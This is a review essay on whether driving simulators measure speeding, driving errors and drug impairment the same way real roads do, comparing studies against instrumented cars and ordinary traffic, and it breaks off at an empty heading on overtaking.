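# Relative and absolute validity of driving and flight simulators for measuring risky behavior

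## What it means for a simulator to be valid

A driving simulator is a set of car controls connected to a computer. The computer reads the steering wheel and pedals, calculates how a real car would respond, and redraws the view of the road to match, usually with engine noise and sometimes with movement of the whole cabin. A flight simulator works the same way with a cockpit. *Driving simulator validation studies* (Blana, 1996), a literature review from the University of Leeds, reports that driving simulators began as training equipment in the Second World War and that researchers began using them in the early 1960s to study how drivers deal with the vehicle and the road. The main concern in training is whether practice in the simulator carries over to the real machine, while in research it is whether we can learn anything from people's behavior in the simulator about their behavior outside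 it.

Simulator equipment varies widely. A desktop simulator is a computer screen with a steering wheel and pedals. A fixed-base simulator usually adds a cabin and a wider picture, but it doesn't move. The one used in *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed* (Knapper, Christoph and colleagues, 2015) had a real car seat and three screens that gave a 180-degree view. A moving-base simulator tilts and shifts the cabin so that the driver feels some of the acceleration. *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2015) tested one at the carmaker Daimler that holds a full-size Mercedes mock-up inside a dome 7.5 meters across. The dome rides on six actuators along a 12.5-meter rail. Even this simulator reproduces only part of the real motion. In one of its two set-ups, it reproduces 70 percent of the sideways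 movement and 18 percent of the movement forward and back. Aviation's counterpart is the full-flight simulator, which has a replica of one aircraft type's cockpit on a motion platform.

Researchers use simulators to study risky behavior because nobody gets hurt. An experimenter can't ask a drunk driver to overtake into oncoming traffic on a real road, or a pilot to continue into a storm in a real aircraft. Simulators also let the experimenter control traffic and weather, so every participant can face exactly the same situation, which never happens in real traffic. But the safety of a simulator is also the main reason to doubt its results, since a driver who can't be injured may drive differently.

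A common summary of the evidence is that simulators rank conditions correctly but get absolute levels wrong: drivers slow down for the same things as on the road, though from a baseline speed that is too high or too low. Knapper and colleagues reviewed earlier work on driving speed and found this pattern in most studies. How well the summary holds up depends partly on what counts as a correct ranking, and studies that use the same terms don't always mean the same thing by them.

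### Physical fidelity and behavioral validity

Much of that vocabulary comes from *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car* (Blaauw, 1982). Blaauw compared a fixed-base simulator with an instrumented vehicle, a real car fitted with sensors that record speed, position and control movements. Later authors credit the paper with two distinctions.

A simulator's physical fidelity is distinct from its behavioral validity. Physical fidelity, which many papers call physical validity, is how closely the simulator's controls, picture, sound and motion resemble those of the real vehicle. Behavioral validity is how closely people's behavior in the simulator matches their behavior in the real task. Blana traces this distinction to work by Mudd in 1968 and McCormick in 1970, but early simulator studies paid more attention to the hardware than to the drivers.

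Researchers disagree about how physical and behavioral validity relate. Blana calls physical validity a necessary condition for behavioral validity, so researchers should verify the simulator before studying the behavior of people in it. Klüver and colleagues cite findings that fit poorly with this view. In experiments on sideways motion, reproducing 60 to 70 percent of the true movement led to better driving performance and felt more real than reproducing 100 percent. In another study, a more faithful picture did not improve driving at all. Blana's rule makes sense as a check on equipment, because braking data mean little if the simulated brakes do not slow the car as real brakes would. But the rule does not imply that every increase in the simulator's realism makes driving more realistic.

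Face validity is whether the simulator looks and feels right to the people who use it or pay for it. It can affect how seriously participants take the task, but Blana warns against substituting it for measurement and cites work on a Swedish simulator in which greater face validity did not necessarily improve behavioral validity. Perceptual validity, which *The validity of a low cost simulator* lists separately, is whether drivers get the cues they need to judge distance, speed and acceleration. The same paper ranks behavioral validity as the most important kind for research, and most authors agree.

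### Absolute, relative and interactive relative validity

Blaauw also divides behavioral validity into absolute and relative validity. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same numerical values as the real setting, within a stated margin. It has relative validity if a change in conditions moves behavior in the same direction, and by a similar amount, in both settings.

Blana complained that several research groups had claimed absolute validity without reporting how large a difference they were prepared to ignore, which made the label arbitrary.

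Authors disagree about whether "by a similar amount" belongs in the definition of relative validity. Klüver and colleagues report that Blaauw's original definition required only differences "of the same order and direction", and that several later authors added a requirement of equal size. They credit Wang and colleagues (2010) with pointing out that the looser definition requires a simulator only to put the conditions in the right order, while the stricter one also requires it to get the intervals between them right. Klüver and colleagues adopt the stricter definition. Blana instead uses "absolute" when the differences between conditions are about equal in size, which most later authors would call relative.

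Even a single paper can be inconsistent about which definition it uses. Knapper and colleagues define relative validity as change in the same direction "with comparable amplitude", and illustrate it with drivers who are suddenly blindfolded and brake in both settings, though not with the same force. But a driver who was not already braking starts from zero in both settings, so a difference in braking force is a difference in the size of the effect. Unless the two forces are close, the example fits the loose definition better than their own.

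Suppose a road authority lays rumble strips (raised bands across the lane) on the approach to a junction, and mean speed there drops from 84 to 79 km/h. Four simulators of the same junction might produce the following results.

| Setting | Without strips (km/h) | With strips (km/h) | Effect of strips (km/h) | What matches the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real road | 84 | 79 | −5 | |
| Simulator A | 84 | 79 | −5 | Level and effect |
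| Simulator B | 92 | 87 | −5 | Effect only |
| Simulator C | 92 | 80 | −12 | Direction only |
| Simulator D | 92 | 93 | +1 | Nothing |

Simulator A has absolute validity, and therefore also relative validity. In simulator B, everyone drives 8 km/h faster than on the real road, but the authority still learns how much the strips reduce speed. Simulator C correctly shows that the strips slow drivers down, but the reduction it shows is more than twice the real one. It has relative validity under Blaauw's wording but not under the strict wording. Simulator D would lead the authority to drop the strips even though they work.

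C is the case to worry about because it is easy to miss and occurs in practice. A researcher who ran only the condition with strips in C would find 80 km/h against 79 and conclude that the simulator was nearly perfect, but a match in one condition doesn't show that the strips have the same effect in the simulator as on the road. *Perceptual countermeasures* (Fildes, Godley and colleagues, 1997) reports that with strips of this kind, average speed fell by 2 percent on the road and by 8 percent in the simulator.

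A simulator that matches speeds on the road exactly must also match the effect of a road measure such as strips, but one that matches them only within a margin may not. For example, if strips reduce speeds on the road from 84 to 79 km/h, a simulator that gives 81 km/h without strips and 82 km/h with them is within 3 km/h of both values, yet its drivers speed up. In general, if each of two levels may be off by *m*, the difference between them may be off by 2*m*. So a margin that is adequate for estimating how fast people drive can be useless for detecting an effect of 5 km/h.

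A third form of validity, which Triggs, Godley and Fildes (2002) called interactive, or dynamic, relative validity, requires the profile of behavior along a stretch of road to have the same shape in the simulator and a real car. To test for it, they had 24 people drive an instrumented car and 20 others drive a simulator past three sites with rumble strips and three matching sites without. The sites were approaches to stop signs, left curves and right curves, where drivers have to slow down. They also compared average speeds.

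Averages can hide a large mismatch between the road and the simulator. Suppose the strips lower speed by 2, 4, 7 and 7 km/h at four successive points before the junction on the road, and by 7, 7, 4 and 2 km/h in the simulator. The average effect is 5 km/h in both, so the simulator has relative validity for mean speed by the strictest definition. But when drivers reach the junction, where a collision would happen, the strips lower their speed by 7 km/h on the road and only 2 km/h in the simulator.

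These labels apply to a simulator's use for a particular task or measure, not to the simulator as a whole. *Driving simulator validity*, a survey that covers the simulator of the Dutch institute TNO and several others, concluded that mid-level simulators generally show absolute validity for route choice and relative validity for speed and lateral control. Knapper and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, every task in every simulator needs its own comparison with the road, but that making all those comparisons would forfeit the savings in cost and danger that made the simulator attractive. For the most dangerous maneuvers, researchers cannot ethically run the road half of the comparison, so they have to validate the simulator on milder behavior and hope that the result extends to the rest.

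### What drivers can do and what they choose to do

The definitions so far treat all measures alike, but Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, argued in a 1991 book for distinguishing performance from behavior. As Blana quotes him, performance is what the driver "can do", which depends on perceptual and motor skill, and behavior is what the driver "in fact does do". The two differ because driving is what Näätänen and Summala (1976) call a "self-paced" task, in which drivers set the difficulty by choosing how fast to go and how much room to leave. A highly skilled driver can use that skill to keep a wider margin of safety or to drive faster.

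The distinction causes little trouble when measuring steering skill. Someone told to stay in the lane will try to do so in both a car and a simulator, and if the results differ, the likely causes are the picture, the feel of the wheel and the missing motion. The distinction matters more for risk-taking. Two people may judge equally well that a gap in traffic lasts five seconds, yet one pulls out and the other waits because they differ in what they stand to gain and lose by going. In a simulator, a collision has no real consequences, and engineers can't correct that the way they can improve the steering model.

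Evans concluded that researchers cannot study driver behavior in laboratories, simulators or instrumented vehicles at all. Blana argues that driving in an instrumented vehicle may be as artificial as driving in a simulator, because people know that the car is not theirs and often have an experimenter in it with them. If she is right, close agreement between a simulator and an instrumented vehicle is weaker evidence of the simulator's validity than it looks, because people under observation may be equally careful in both. At the time of her review, she knew of no study that had compared driving in instrumented vehicles with driving in ordinary traffic.

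Evans's exclusion seems too strong if taken literally. People choose speeds and gaps in a simulator, and researchers can check whether those choices resemble their everyday ones, for instance by filming passing drivers who do not know about the study. But his distinction rightly puts the burden of proof on researchers who use simulators to study behavior. Good agreement on lane keeping is evidence only about performance, so it does not justify trusting the same simulator to measure how willing drivers are to take risks.

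Simulated and real driving are also harder to compare when the behavior is riskier. Blana uses a scheme that divides driving into a control level (holding the lane and the speed, mostly automatic), a tactical level (overtaking, crossing, accepting a gap) and a strategic level (planning the trip). She argues that tests of absolute and relative validity work best at the control level, where the variables are simple. At the tactical level, which includes most dangerous maneuvers, the outcome also depends on what other road users do, and it is much harder to be sure that drivers in the simulator and on the road faced the same decision.

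### When relative validity is enough

Absolute validity is a demanding standard, and many researchers think they can do without it. They usually cite Törnros, who in 1998 compared driving in a real and a simulated road tunnel. According to Knapper and colleagues, Törnros held that relative validity may, "with care", be enough for generalizing to real driving. Klüver and colleagues reason that most simulator studies compare conditions, such as driving with and without a phone, so an error that is the same in every condition drops out when one condition's value is subtracted from another's.

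Törnros's argument is sound for some questions. Simulator B in the table is enough to decide between strips and no strips, or between strips and another measure that cuts speed by 3 km/h. Simulator C can also show that strips are better than no strips, since it gets the direction right, but it can reliably pick the better of two measures only if it exaggerates both to the same degree. So when the size of an effect matters, the argument requires the strict definition of relative validity, and studies that established only a common direction cannot rely on it.

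Some questions are about levels. Klüver and colleagues mention how long drivers need to take back control from an automated system, and the threshold at which a driver-assistance system should step in. Another example is how many people speed. Suppose the limit at the junction is 90 km/h and individual speeds are normally distributed around the mean with a standard deviation of 8 km/h. On the road, the strips then cut the share of drivers over the limit from about 23 percent to about 8 percent. In simulator B, where the effect on mean speed is exactly right, the share falls from about 60 percent to about 35 percent. The level is badly wrong, as expected, but so is the effect, which is a drop of 25 percentage points compared with 14 on the road. Relative validity for the mean does not carry over to the share of people beyond a fixed threshold, because the change in that share depends on where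 the mean starts.

Crashes are an extreme case of the same problem. An overtaking maneuver ends in a collision when the safety margin, the time between the end of the maneuver and the arrival of the next vehicle, runs out. Very few maneuvers on the road end this way. If every driver in the simulator left one second less than in reality, the differences in average margin between conditions would stay the same, but the number of collisions could be many times too high. Rudin-Brown, Williamson and Lenné, in *Can driving simulation be used to predict changes in real-world crash risk?*, therefore tell policy makers not to expect a simulator to predict the number of collisions precisely. They still recommend simulation as a first step in evaluating new safety measures.

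## Speeding and driving errors in a simulator and in an instrumented car

The most direct check on a simulator is to have the same people drive it and an instrumented car on matching routes, and to record the same measures in both. Some researchers instead use two similar groups of drivers, which halves the work for each driver, but a difference between the settings may then be due to a difference between the groups. In both designs the experimenter sets the tasks and knows who is driving, so a mismatch is easier to trace to the simulator than in a comparison with passing traffic. These experiments only partly support the common summary. A few simulators produced the same values as the road, and several that were judged relatively valid got the size of an effect wrong by a factor of two or more.

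### How fast people drive

In a 1982 study by Blaauw, inexperienced and experienced drivers drove along a straight road in the fixed-base simulator of the Dutch institute TNO and in an instrumented car. They controlled their speed and lane position, sometimes as accurately as they chose and sometimes under instructions to be accurate. Speed control had good absolute and relative validity. Lane-keeping had only relative validity, which Blaauw attributed to drivers not being able to feel the car drift sideways in a fixed cabin. However, a straight road is an easy test of speed because drivers have little reason to slow down.

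The TNO simulator also separated novices from experienced drivers more sharply than the car did. Blaauw described this as greater sensitivity, which is useful for detecting inexperience. The sharper separation is not a problem if the simulator merely measured the same gap with less noise. But if the simulator widened the gap, estimates of how much worse novices drive would be too high.

Most later experiments found different speeds in the two settings. For example, Knapper and colleagues report that in Törnros's 1998 comparison of a real and a simulated road tunnel, people drove faster in the fixed-base simulator, which had relative but not absolute validity for mean speed.

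Knapper and colleagues' own experiment shows how large the difference can be. Sixteen people aged 27 to 59 drove a 42-kilometer route around The Hague twice in an instrumented car, and drove a computer model of the same roads twice in a fixed-base simulator. (Another five took part, but one got simulator sickness and the car's recorder failed for the other four.) On some stretches they only had to drive, and on others they also had to find their way with a navigation system or a paper map. Their average speeds were as follows.

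| Road and task | Instrumented car (km/h) | Simulator (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| City street, limit 50, driving only | 44.3 and 45.2 | 51.6 |
| Motorway, limit 100, driving only | 101.1 and 100.9 | 104.3 |
| City street, limit 50, navigation system | 45.0 | 48.3 |
| City street, limit 50, paper map | 47.5 | 49.0 |

Where the table gives two figures for the car, they come from drives about four weeks apart. The two figures are nearly the same, so day-to-day variation can't explain the higher speeds in the simulator. The gap was about 7 km/h in the city and about 3 km/h on the motorway, so no single correction would make the simulator match the car. In the city, the average speed exceeded the limit in the simulator but not in the car, so the simulator would wrongly suggest that the typical driver speeds on that street. Real speedometers read a little high and the simulator's did not, but a 5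 percent error, the example Knapper and colleagues use, would account for the whole gap only on the motorway.

Drivers often go faster in a simulator than in a real car, but some studies found the opposite or no significant difference. In the rumble-strip experiment by Godley, Triggs and Fildes (2002), people generally drove faster in the instrumented car than in the simulator. Knapper and colleagues list two other studies, by Klee and colleagues (1999) and Wang and colleagues (2010), in which speeds in a fixed-base simulator were too low. They also list one by Santos and colleagues (2005) in which a simple simulator produced speeds similar to real driving while a more advanced one produced speeds that were too low. Harms (1996) found no significant difference in mean speed between a moving-base simulator and the road, and Ahlström and colleagues (2012) reported absolute validity for speed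 in a Swedish simulator. Because results vary this much, a correction worked out for one simulator can't be applied to another.

### How much a change of condition affects speed

The rumble-strip experiment is more informative about effects than about levels. The Australian city of Banyule had already laid strips of anti-skid material, one centimeter thick, across the approaches to some suburban junctions and curves and left similar approaches bare, so the researchers could compare treated and untreated sites on real roads. Drivers spent about 45 minutes on a route that included both kinds of site, and the researchers recorded speed, braking, deceleration and lane position from 100 meters before each one. They then modeled the sites in a moving-base simulator at Monash University and had a different group of drivers drive through them.

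The government report on this work, *Perceptual countermeasures*, covers more than the 2002 article. It includes roundabouts, which the article omits, and 24 simulator drivers instead of 20. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety agency, summarizes how the drivers' responses to the strips compared:

| Measure | Stop sign | Roundabout | Left curve | Right curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Similar | Different | Larger reduction in simulator | Similar |
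| Braking | Different | More on road | More on road | More on road |
| Deceleration | Opposite | Different | Similar, but less in simulator | Different |

Speed matched best between the simulator and the instrumented car, with significant correlations everywhere except at the roundabouts. Deceleration matched worst. At the stop signs, where late or weak deceleration can end in a crash, its correlation was significant and negative, so the pattern in the simulator was the reverse of the pattern in the car. Researchers who validated this simulator on speed alone would have missed that problem. Lane position did not correlate significantly on either type of curve, although the strips led drivers to keep further from the center line in both settings.

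Even for speed, simulator and road results can correlate closely when the changes are much larger in one than in the other. These strips lowered average speed about four times as much in the simulator as on the road. The researchers still judged the simulator suitable for testing such road markings, which seems fair for finding out whether a marking slows people down, but not for estimating by how much. In a follow-up, 24 more people drove past simulated strips that they could see but not feel or hear. They slowed less than the drivers who also got the rumble, especially in curves. It is plausible that the rumble adds to the slowing, but without road data the researchers could not determine how much of the real effect comes from it.

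Speeds in the simulator and the instrumented car corresponded worst at the roundabouts, which also caused much of the sickness among the simulator drivers. The ATSB's summary suggests that the simulated roundabout was unrealistic and made participants uncomfortable. The 2002 article alone gives a better impression of the simulator than the whole experiment supports.

In Knapper and colleagues' wayfinding task, by contrast, the effect was too small in the simulator. Drivers went faster with the paper map than with the navigation system, by 2.5 km/h in the car and by 0.7 km/h in the simulator. Knapper and colleagues count this as evidence of relative validity because the direction was the same and the two effects did not differ significantly. With 16 drivers, however, such a test can detect only large differences, and the simulated effect was less than a third of the real one. Also, everyone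 on the road used the navigation system first and the map second, while in the simulator the order varied. Drivers may have gone faster with the map on the road partly because they had driven the route before.

The same experiment included a phone call in which drivers had to answer questions, such as listing as many rivers as they could. Drivers slowed down during the call in both settings, but the reduction was statistically significant only where the limit was 80 or 100 km/h. It was somewhat larger in the simulator, and in two of the four speed zones the difference between the simulated and the real effect came close to significance (p = 0.052 and 0.075). Drivers held the phone in the simulator but talked hands-free in the car, and there is some evidence that hand-held calls slow drivers more. Speed variability in the 100 km/h zone failed the researchers' own test of relative validity,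 because phoning made speed less steady in the simulator but hardly affected its steadiness on the road.

*Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator*, by Krause, Yilmaz and Bengler, comes closer to risky behavior because it measures speeding itself. The experiment tested a smartphone app that tells drivers what speed will get them to the next traffic light while it is green. The app never recommends a speed above the limit. Twenty people, nearly all men between 25 and 35, drove a 6.5-kilometer stretch of main road north of Munich with seven sets of lights, both in a BMW and in a fixed-base simulator. The researchers measured the share of the distance they drove at more than 5 km/h over the limit.

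When the traffic lights were coordinated to give a steady driver a run of greens, the app reduced speeding from 21.4 to 14.9 percent of the distance driven on the road and from 40 to 22.7 percent in the simulator. The reduction was 6.5 percentage points on the road and 17.3 in the simulator. Some of that difference arose because there was more speeding in the simulator to begin with, but the proportional reduction was also larger there, at 43 percent against 30.

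Krause and colleagues had two earlier simulator experiments with the app. When they recalculated those results with the same measure, speeding had fallen from 48.9 to 20.8 percent in one and from 42.5 to 22.3 percent in the other. They rightly call the effect reproducible, but all three simulator experiments overstated the app's effect on the road. Repeating a simulator study guards against chance results but does not correct an error that every run shares.

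The app reduced fuel consumption in the simulator but not on the road. In the simulator, coordinating the traffic lights cut consumption by 12 percent, and the app saved a further six percentage points. On the road, coordination saved around 7 percent and the app saved nothing more. Drivers used 5.9 liters per 100 kilometers without it and 6.0 with it. A fault in the simulator's brakes slowed the car too much when drivers released the accelerator, which may have distorted the fuel figures, but an earlier simulator study without that fault also found a large saving.

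Krause and colleagues also checked whether the people who sped most in the simulator sped most in the car. The correlation was 0.81 with the app and 0.60 in suburban streets. On the main road without the app, it was 0.36 with coordinated lights and 0.31 without them, and neither figure is statistically significant for 20 people. The simulator was therefore worst at identifying individual speeders when nothing was guiding their speed, which is when speeding is most a matter of choice.

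In these examples, simulators exaggerated effects more often than they understated them. In another case of exaggeration, cited by Knapper and colleagues, Bittner and colleagues (2002) found that drivers in a moving-base simulator entered easy curves faster than on the road and difficult ones more slowly, so the simulator overstated how much drivers slow down for a difficult curve. But the simulator understated the effect in the map result, so researchers can't assume that a simulated effect is an upper limit on the real one.

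### Driving errors

Other experiments count driving errors. Shechtman, Classen and colleagues (2009) had the same 39 people make a right turn and a left turn at real intersections and at copies of them in a simulator, and counted several types of error. The difference between right and left turns did not depend on the setting for any type of error, which they took as a sign of relative validity. They also found no significant difference between the road and the simulator for errors in lane-keeping, looking around and what they call "adjustment to stimuli", and claimed absolute validity for these types.

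That second claim is too strong for the evidence. A study with a sample of 39 can easily miss a difference that matters, and Shechtman and colleagues describe their results as early support and call for a larger follow-up. The relative claim also has a weakness, because a test of relative validity depends on which condition the researchers vary. If right and left turns produce about the same number of errors on the road, even a poor simulator can pass. Varying something known to cause errors would be a harder test.

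*A validation study of driving errors using a driving simulator* compared 47 drivers from Western Australia, aged 18 to 69, on the road and in a simulator. The drivers did not differ significantly between the two settings in how they checked mirrors, looked left and right, kept to a speed, approached intersections or obeyed lights and stop signs. The paper describes this as early support for relative validity, although comparing averages between the two settings bears on absolute validity. In the University of Minnesota's *Simulation Validation*, 26 volunteers drove a route beside the campus and then a similar computer-generated one, and the researchers concluded that driving in the simulator closely paralleled real driving.

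One count of errors agrees closely enough between the simulator and the road to be convincing without a significance test. Knapper and colleagues recorded how often drivers took, or were about to take, a wrong turn. With the navigation system, drivers averaged 0.13 errors on the road and none in the simulator, and with the paper map they averaged 1.5 on the road and 1.44 in the simulator. Both the number of errors and the effect of the map matched, although average speeds in the same experiment did not. Wrong turns depend on how well people can navigate while driving, and the safety of a simulator gives them no reason to make more.

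Agreement seems to weaken when drivers have to respond to other people. *Driver behaviour validity in driving simulators* compared when drivers began to brake before urban intersections in real and simulated driving. Braking differed between the two, and the difference was larger where the driver had to give way. Changing the simulator's settings also changed some of the results. The paper therefore warns against relying on simulator data alone to design systems that assist drivers at intersections. In *Driving errors, estimated performance and individual characteristics*, Faschina, Stieglitz and colleagues (2021) similarly note that a simulator may place different demands on a driver's ability to adapt than a real drive does. A driver who must give way has to judge what the other car will do and decide when to brake, so it makes sense that agreement on mirror checks would not guarantee agreement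 on braking.

### Cannabis, alcohol and lack of sleep

Testing the effects of drugs on driving is one of the main uses of simulators, but for a long time almost nobody had given the same people the same drug both in a simulator and on the road. Veldstra, Bosker and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, knew of only one such study. Volkerts and colleagues (1992) had given people sleeping pills at night and tested their driving afterwards. The pills made them weave more on the road but did not affect their steering in the simulator. Volkerts and colleagues suspected that the simulator was not sensitive enough, but also suggested that its curve-following task may have kept people more alert than the monotonous motorway drive did.

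Veldstra and colleagues tried to remove that ambiguity by making the two drives equally demanding. Twenty-four people with an average age of 23.6 took capsules of dronabinol, a medical form of THC, the main active substance in cannabis. Each person took a placebo, a 10 mg dose and a 20 mg dose on separate days, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which one it was. On each day they drove for an hour on a motorway and later on a simulated rural road. The researchers measured weaving as the standard deviation of the car's position in the lane. They also measured how long the drivers took to react when following a car that kept changing speed.

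| Measure and setting | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving, road (cm) | 19.58 | 20.99 | 22.05 |
| Weaving, simulator (cm) | 20.27 | 21.13 | 23.27 |
| Reaction to lead car, road (seconds) | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Reaction to lead car, simulator (seconds) | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.73 |

This is among the best matches between simulator and road in the literature on weaving. Weaving in the simulator was within about 1.2 cm of weaving on the road at every dose, and it rose with the dose in both settings. The increases over placebo matched less well. The smaller dose added 1.4 cm on the road and 0.9 cm in the simulator, and the larger dose added 2.5 cm on the road and 3.0 cm in the simulator. Both doses differed significantly from placebo on the road, but only the larger one did in the simulator.

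The small dose's effect in the simulator did not differ significantly from its effect on the road, so this result does not show that the simulator cannot detect a small dose. But people seemed to vary more in the simulator, so the same average effect came with more uncertainty. This matters because researchers often judge a drug by whether the effect of a blood alcohol level of 0.5 grams per liter on weaving falls inside the confidence interval for the drug's effect. With the wider interval, a researcher who had only the simulator could have dismissed the 10 mg dose as having no significant effect, and could also have exaggerated the danger of the 20 mg dose, whose upper bound was higher than on the road.

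Results from the car-following task matched less well between the two settings. In the simulator, reactions slowed steadily as the dose rose, but on the road they were slowest at 10 mg. On the road, drivers also tended to overreact to the lead car's changes of speed, which they hardly did in the simulator. Veldstra and colleagues conclude that the car-following tests were not comparable. They do claim absolute validity for how closely the driver's pattern of speed changes tracked the lead car's, because they consider the difference between settings negligible. However, their table gives that difference an effect size of 0.19, and their limit was 0.01.

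The failure may be due more to differences between the tasks than to the simulator. The lead car drove at around 100 km/h on the road and up to 80 km/h in the simulator, where its speed changes were also faster. Other traffic sometimes got in the way on the motorway. Only about half of the 24 drivers seem to have provided complete data for the reaction-time comparison, judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests. The reversed order of the two doses is therefore only weak evidence that the simulator ranks doses wrongly, though it doesn't support the claim that the simulator ranks them correctly.

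For alcohol, Veldstra and colleagues cite two simulator studies from 2011, one by their own group, in which weaving rose with blood alcohol in the same way as Louwerens and colleagues had found on the road in 1987. This supports relative validity, but less firmly than the THC trial does, because the simulator and road results come from different people and experiments.

A clearer failure of simulator validity comes from a sleepiness study by Hallvig and colleagues (2013), which compared day and night driving on a real road and in an advanced moving-base simulator. According to Knapper and colleagues, people drove faster in the simulator, and their speed there was the same by day and by night. They conclude that the simulator had neither absolute nor relative validity for speed, which implies that night driving did change speed on the road. If so, someone who tested sleepy drivers only in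 that simulator would have wrongly concluded that they do not adjust their speed.

In the THC trial, drivers on the motorway were told to hold 95 km/h and stay in the middle of the lane as well as they could, so an increase in weaving was a loss of skill. Tired drivers, by contrast, choose how fast to drive, and may slow down because they are afraid of an accident. This difference between weaving and speed may matter here, since the good results for weaving are about what Evans calls performance, not behavior.

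### The real drive is observed too

All of these experiments treat the instrumented car as the standard, so they are open to Blana's objection that driving one may be as artificial as driving a simulator. In Knapper and colleagues' study, two observers sat in the car. The one in front noted interactions with other road users, and the one in the back rated behavior such as choice of speed and distance to other cars. The drivers were told to drive normally and did not know exactly what the observers were recording, but few people drive normally while two strangers observe them. In the THC trial, an instructor ready to intervene sat beside the driver in the car but not in the simulator.

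A difference between the two settings may therefore come from at least two sources, the simulator and the presence of observers in the car. Suppose that people driving alone in their own cars would average 49 km/h on the city street in The Hague, and that the observers made them slow down to 45. The simulator's average of 51.6 would then be about 3 km/h too high rather than 7. Observers may also change the size of an effect. Drivers who want to make a good impression may follow the traffic-light app's advice more closely with an experimenter in the car than they would on their way to work. In that case, even the smaller reduction measured on the road would be larger than the app's effect in everyday driving.

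The order of the drives also makes the car and simulator harder to compare, because practice, boredom and familiarity with the route affect the second drive more than the first. Participants in the THC trial always drove the real car first, as did 18 of the 20 in Krause and colleagues' study and 12 of the 16 in Knapper and colleagues'. In the THC trial, the drug was also wearing off by the time people reached the simulator, although Veldstra and colleagues think the difference in blood levels was too small to account for their results.

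The risk in an instrumented-car study is also limited. Knapper and colleagues told participants that they could refuse any task on the road that made them uncomfortable. Before comparing speeds, they also removed some crashes from the simulator data, and traffic jams, open bridges and refueling stops from the road data. These exclusions make sense for comparing free driving, but they leave out the most dangerous moments in the simulator, which had no equivalent in the road data.

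The participants in The Hague also drove the instrumented cars without observers, using them in place of their own cars for five or six weeks while cameras and sensors recorded each trip. Knapper and colleagues could have used those recordings to measure how much people changed their speed when the two observers were in the car, but they compared the simulator only with the observed drives.

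## Simulator drivers compared with ordinary traffic

Some researchers rebuild a real stretch of road in a simulator and compare the people who drive it with traffic on the real road. They record the traffic with radar guns, cameras or drones, which avoids the influence of observers in the car. The drivers on the road don't know about the study, so they choose their speeds and gaps as they do in everyday life.

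Comparisons with ordinary traffic are limited because different people drive in the two settings. They may differ in age, experience and nationality, and researchers don't know why the drivers on the road behaved as they did. Someone who overtakes on the way to work may be late, for example, a pressure that simulator participants don't face. Participants also know that researchers are watching them. If being watched makes them more careful and the absence of danger makes them less careful, the two effects may partly cancel out, and behavior in the simulator could match behavior in ordinary traffic even though its causes differ.

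### Speed

Bella (2008), in *Driving simulator for speed research on two-lane rural roads*, measured speeds at eleven sites on a road near Rome and had 40 people drive a copy of it in a fixed-base simulator. At nine sites, road and simulator speeds matched closely enough for Bella to claim absolute validity. At the other two, which demanded little of the driver, people drove significantly faster in the simulator, averaging 94 km/h or more.

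Bella suggests that people perceived less risk on the simulated road. This would fit Evans's distinction between performance and behavior, because a sharp curve limits how fast anyone can drive, while on an easy stretch speed is mostly a matter of choice. But drivers may also have misjudged their speed, since a fixed-base simulator lacks the physical sensations of driving fast. We can't determine which explanation is right from speeds alone.

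In Florida, Abdel-Aty, Yan and colleagues (2006), in *Using the UCF Driving Simulator as a Test Bed for High Risk Locations*, rebuilt a large signalized intersection near Orlando, where Alafaya Trail crosses East Colonial Drive. (Yan and colleagues published the work as an article in 2008.) They measured the speeds of 420 vehicles with a radar gun and compared them with those of about 60 people in the simulator. Converted to km/h, the results were:

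| Approach | Mean, road | Mean, simulator | Standard deviation, road | Standard deviation, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alafaya northbound | 70.5 | 70.3 | 10.2 | 13.7 |
| Alafaya southbound | 68.1 | 70.8 | 11.2 | 12.8 |
| Colonial eastbound | 73.8 | 75.3 | 10.1 | 15.2 |
| Colonial westbound | 72.6 | 76.6 | 10.1 | 14.3 |

None of the four differences in mean speed was statistically significant, although the westbound one came very close (p = 0.051). Abdel-Aty and colleagues concluded that the simulator was valid for research on speed. The means do agree well, but speeds varied more in the simulator, significantly so on both approaches of Colonial Drive, which matters for studies of speeding. If speeds were normally distributed, as the researchers' tests suggest, about 19 percent of eastbound drivers in the simulator exceeded the 45 mph (72 km/h) limit by more than 10 mph, nearly three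 times the share on the road, which was about 7 percent.

Validity can also depend on the vehicle. Researchers in Turin compared a fixed-base simulator with camera footage from five points in the Fréjus road tunnel between Italy and France. Fifteen people drove a simulated car through the tunnel, and 20 professional drivers drove a simulated truck. For cars, the researchers found absolute validity for speed but only relative validity for lane position. For trucks, they found relative validity for speed and absolute validity for lane position, and truck speeds were always lower in the simulator than in the tunnel. If the lack of real danger were the only influence, the truck drivers should have driven faster in the simulator. Perhaps professionals follow the rules more strictly when they know they are being recorded. Because different people drove the cars and the trucks, the vehicle may not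 fully explain the difference in results.

The largest error in average speed comes from a simulator at the Beijing University of Technology. *Evaluation of the effects of school zone signs and markings on speed reduction* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that Ding and colleagues compared speeds in this simulator with speeds on a real road. The correlation was 0.99, but people drove about 24 km/h faster in the simulator.

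Zhao and colleagues take the correlation as evidence that the simulator is suitable for studying what slows drivers down. But simulated and real speeds can correlate closely even when the size of an effect differs greatly between them, as it did with the rumble strips. Suppose drivers average 40, 50 and 60 km/h at three points on a real road. Simulated speeds of 64, 74 and 84 km/h would correlate perfectly with these, and so would speeds of 54, 74 and 94 km/h, which double every difference between the points. Both sets are 24 km/h too high on average. A correlation of 0.99 is therefore compatible with strict relative validity but does not establish it.

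This affects how to read Zhao and colleagues' own experiment, in which 30 people drove past simulated schools with 17 combinations of signs and road markings. In every design with a speed limit sign, average speed stayed above the school-zone limit of 30 km/h, which the researchers attribute to the simulator's known error. They may be right, but subtracting 24 km/h from each result would correct it only if the error near schools were the same as on the straight section where Ding and colleagues measured it. All formulas for correcting simulator speeds depend on a similar assumption.

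Zhao and colleagues also compared simulated and real speeds near a school before and after workers painted crossing markings on the road. The simulated and real speeds followed a similar trend, both with and without the markings. A stronger test would compare how much the markings reduced speed in the simulator and on the road.

### Overtaking

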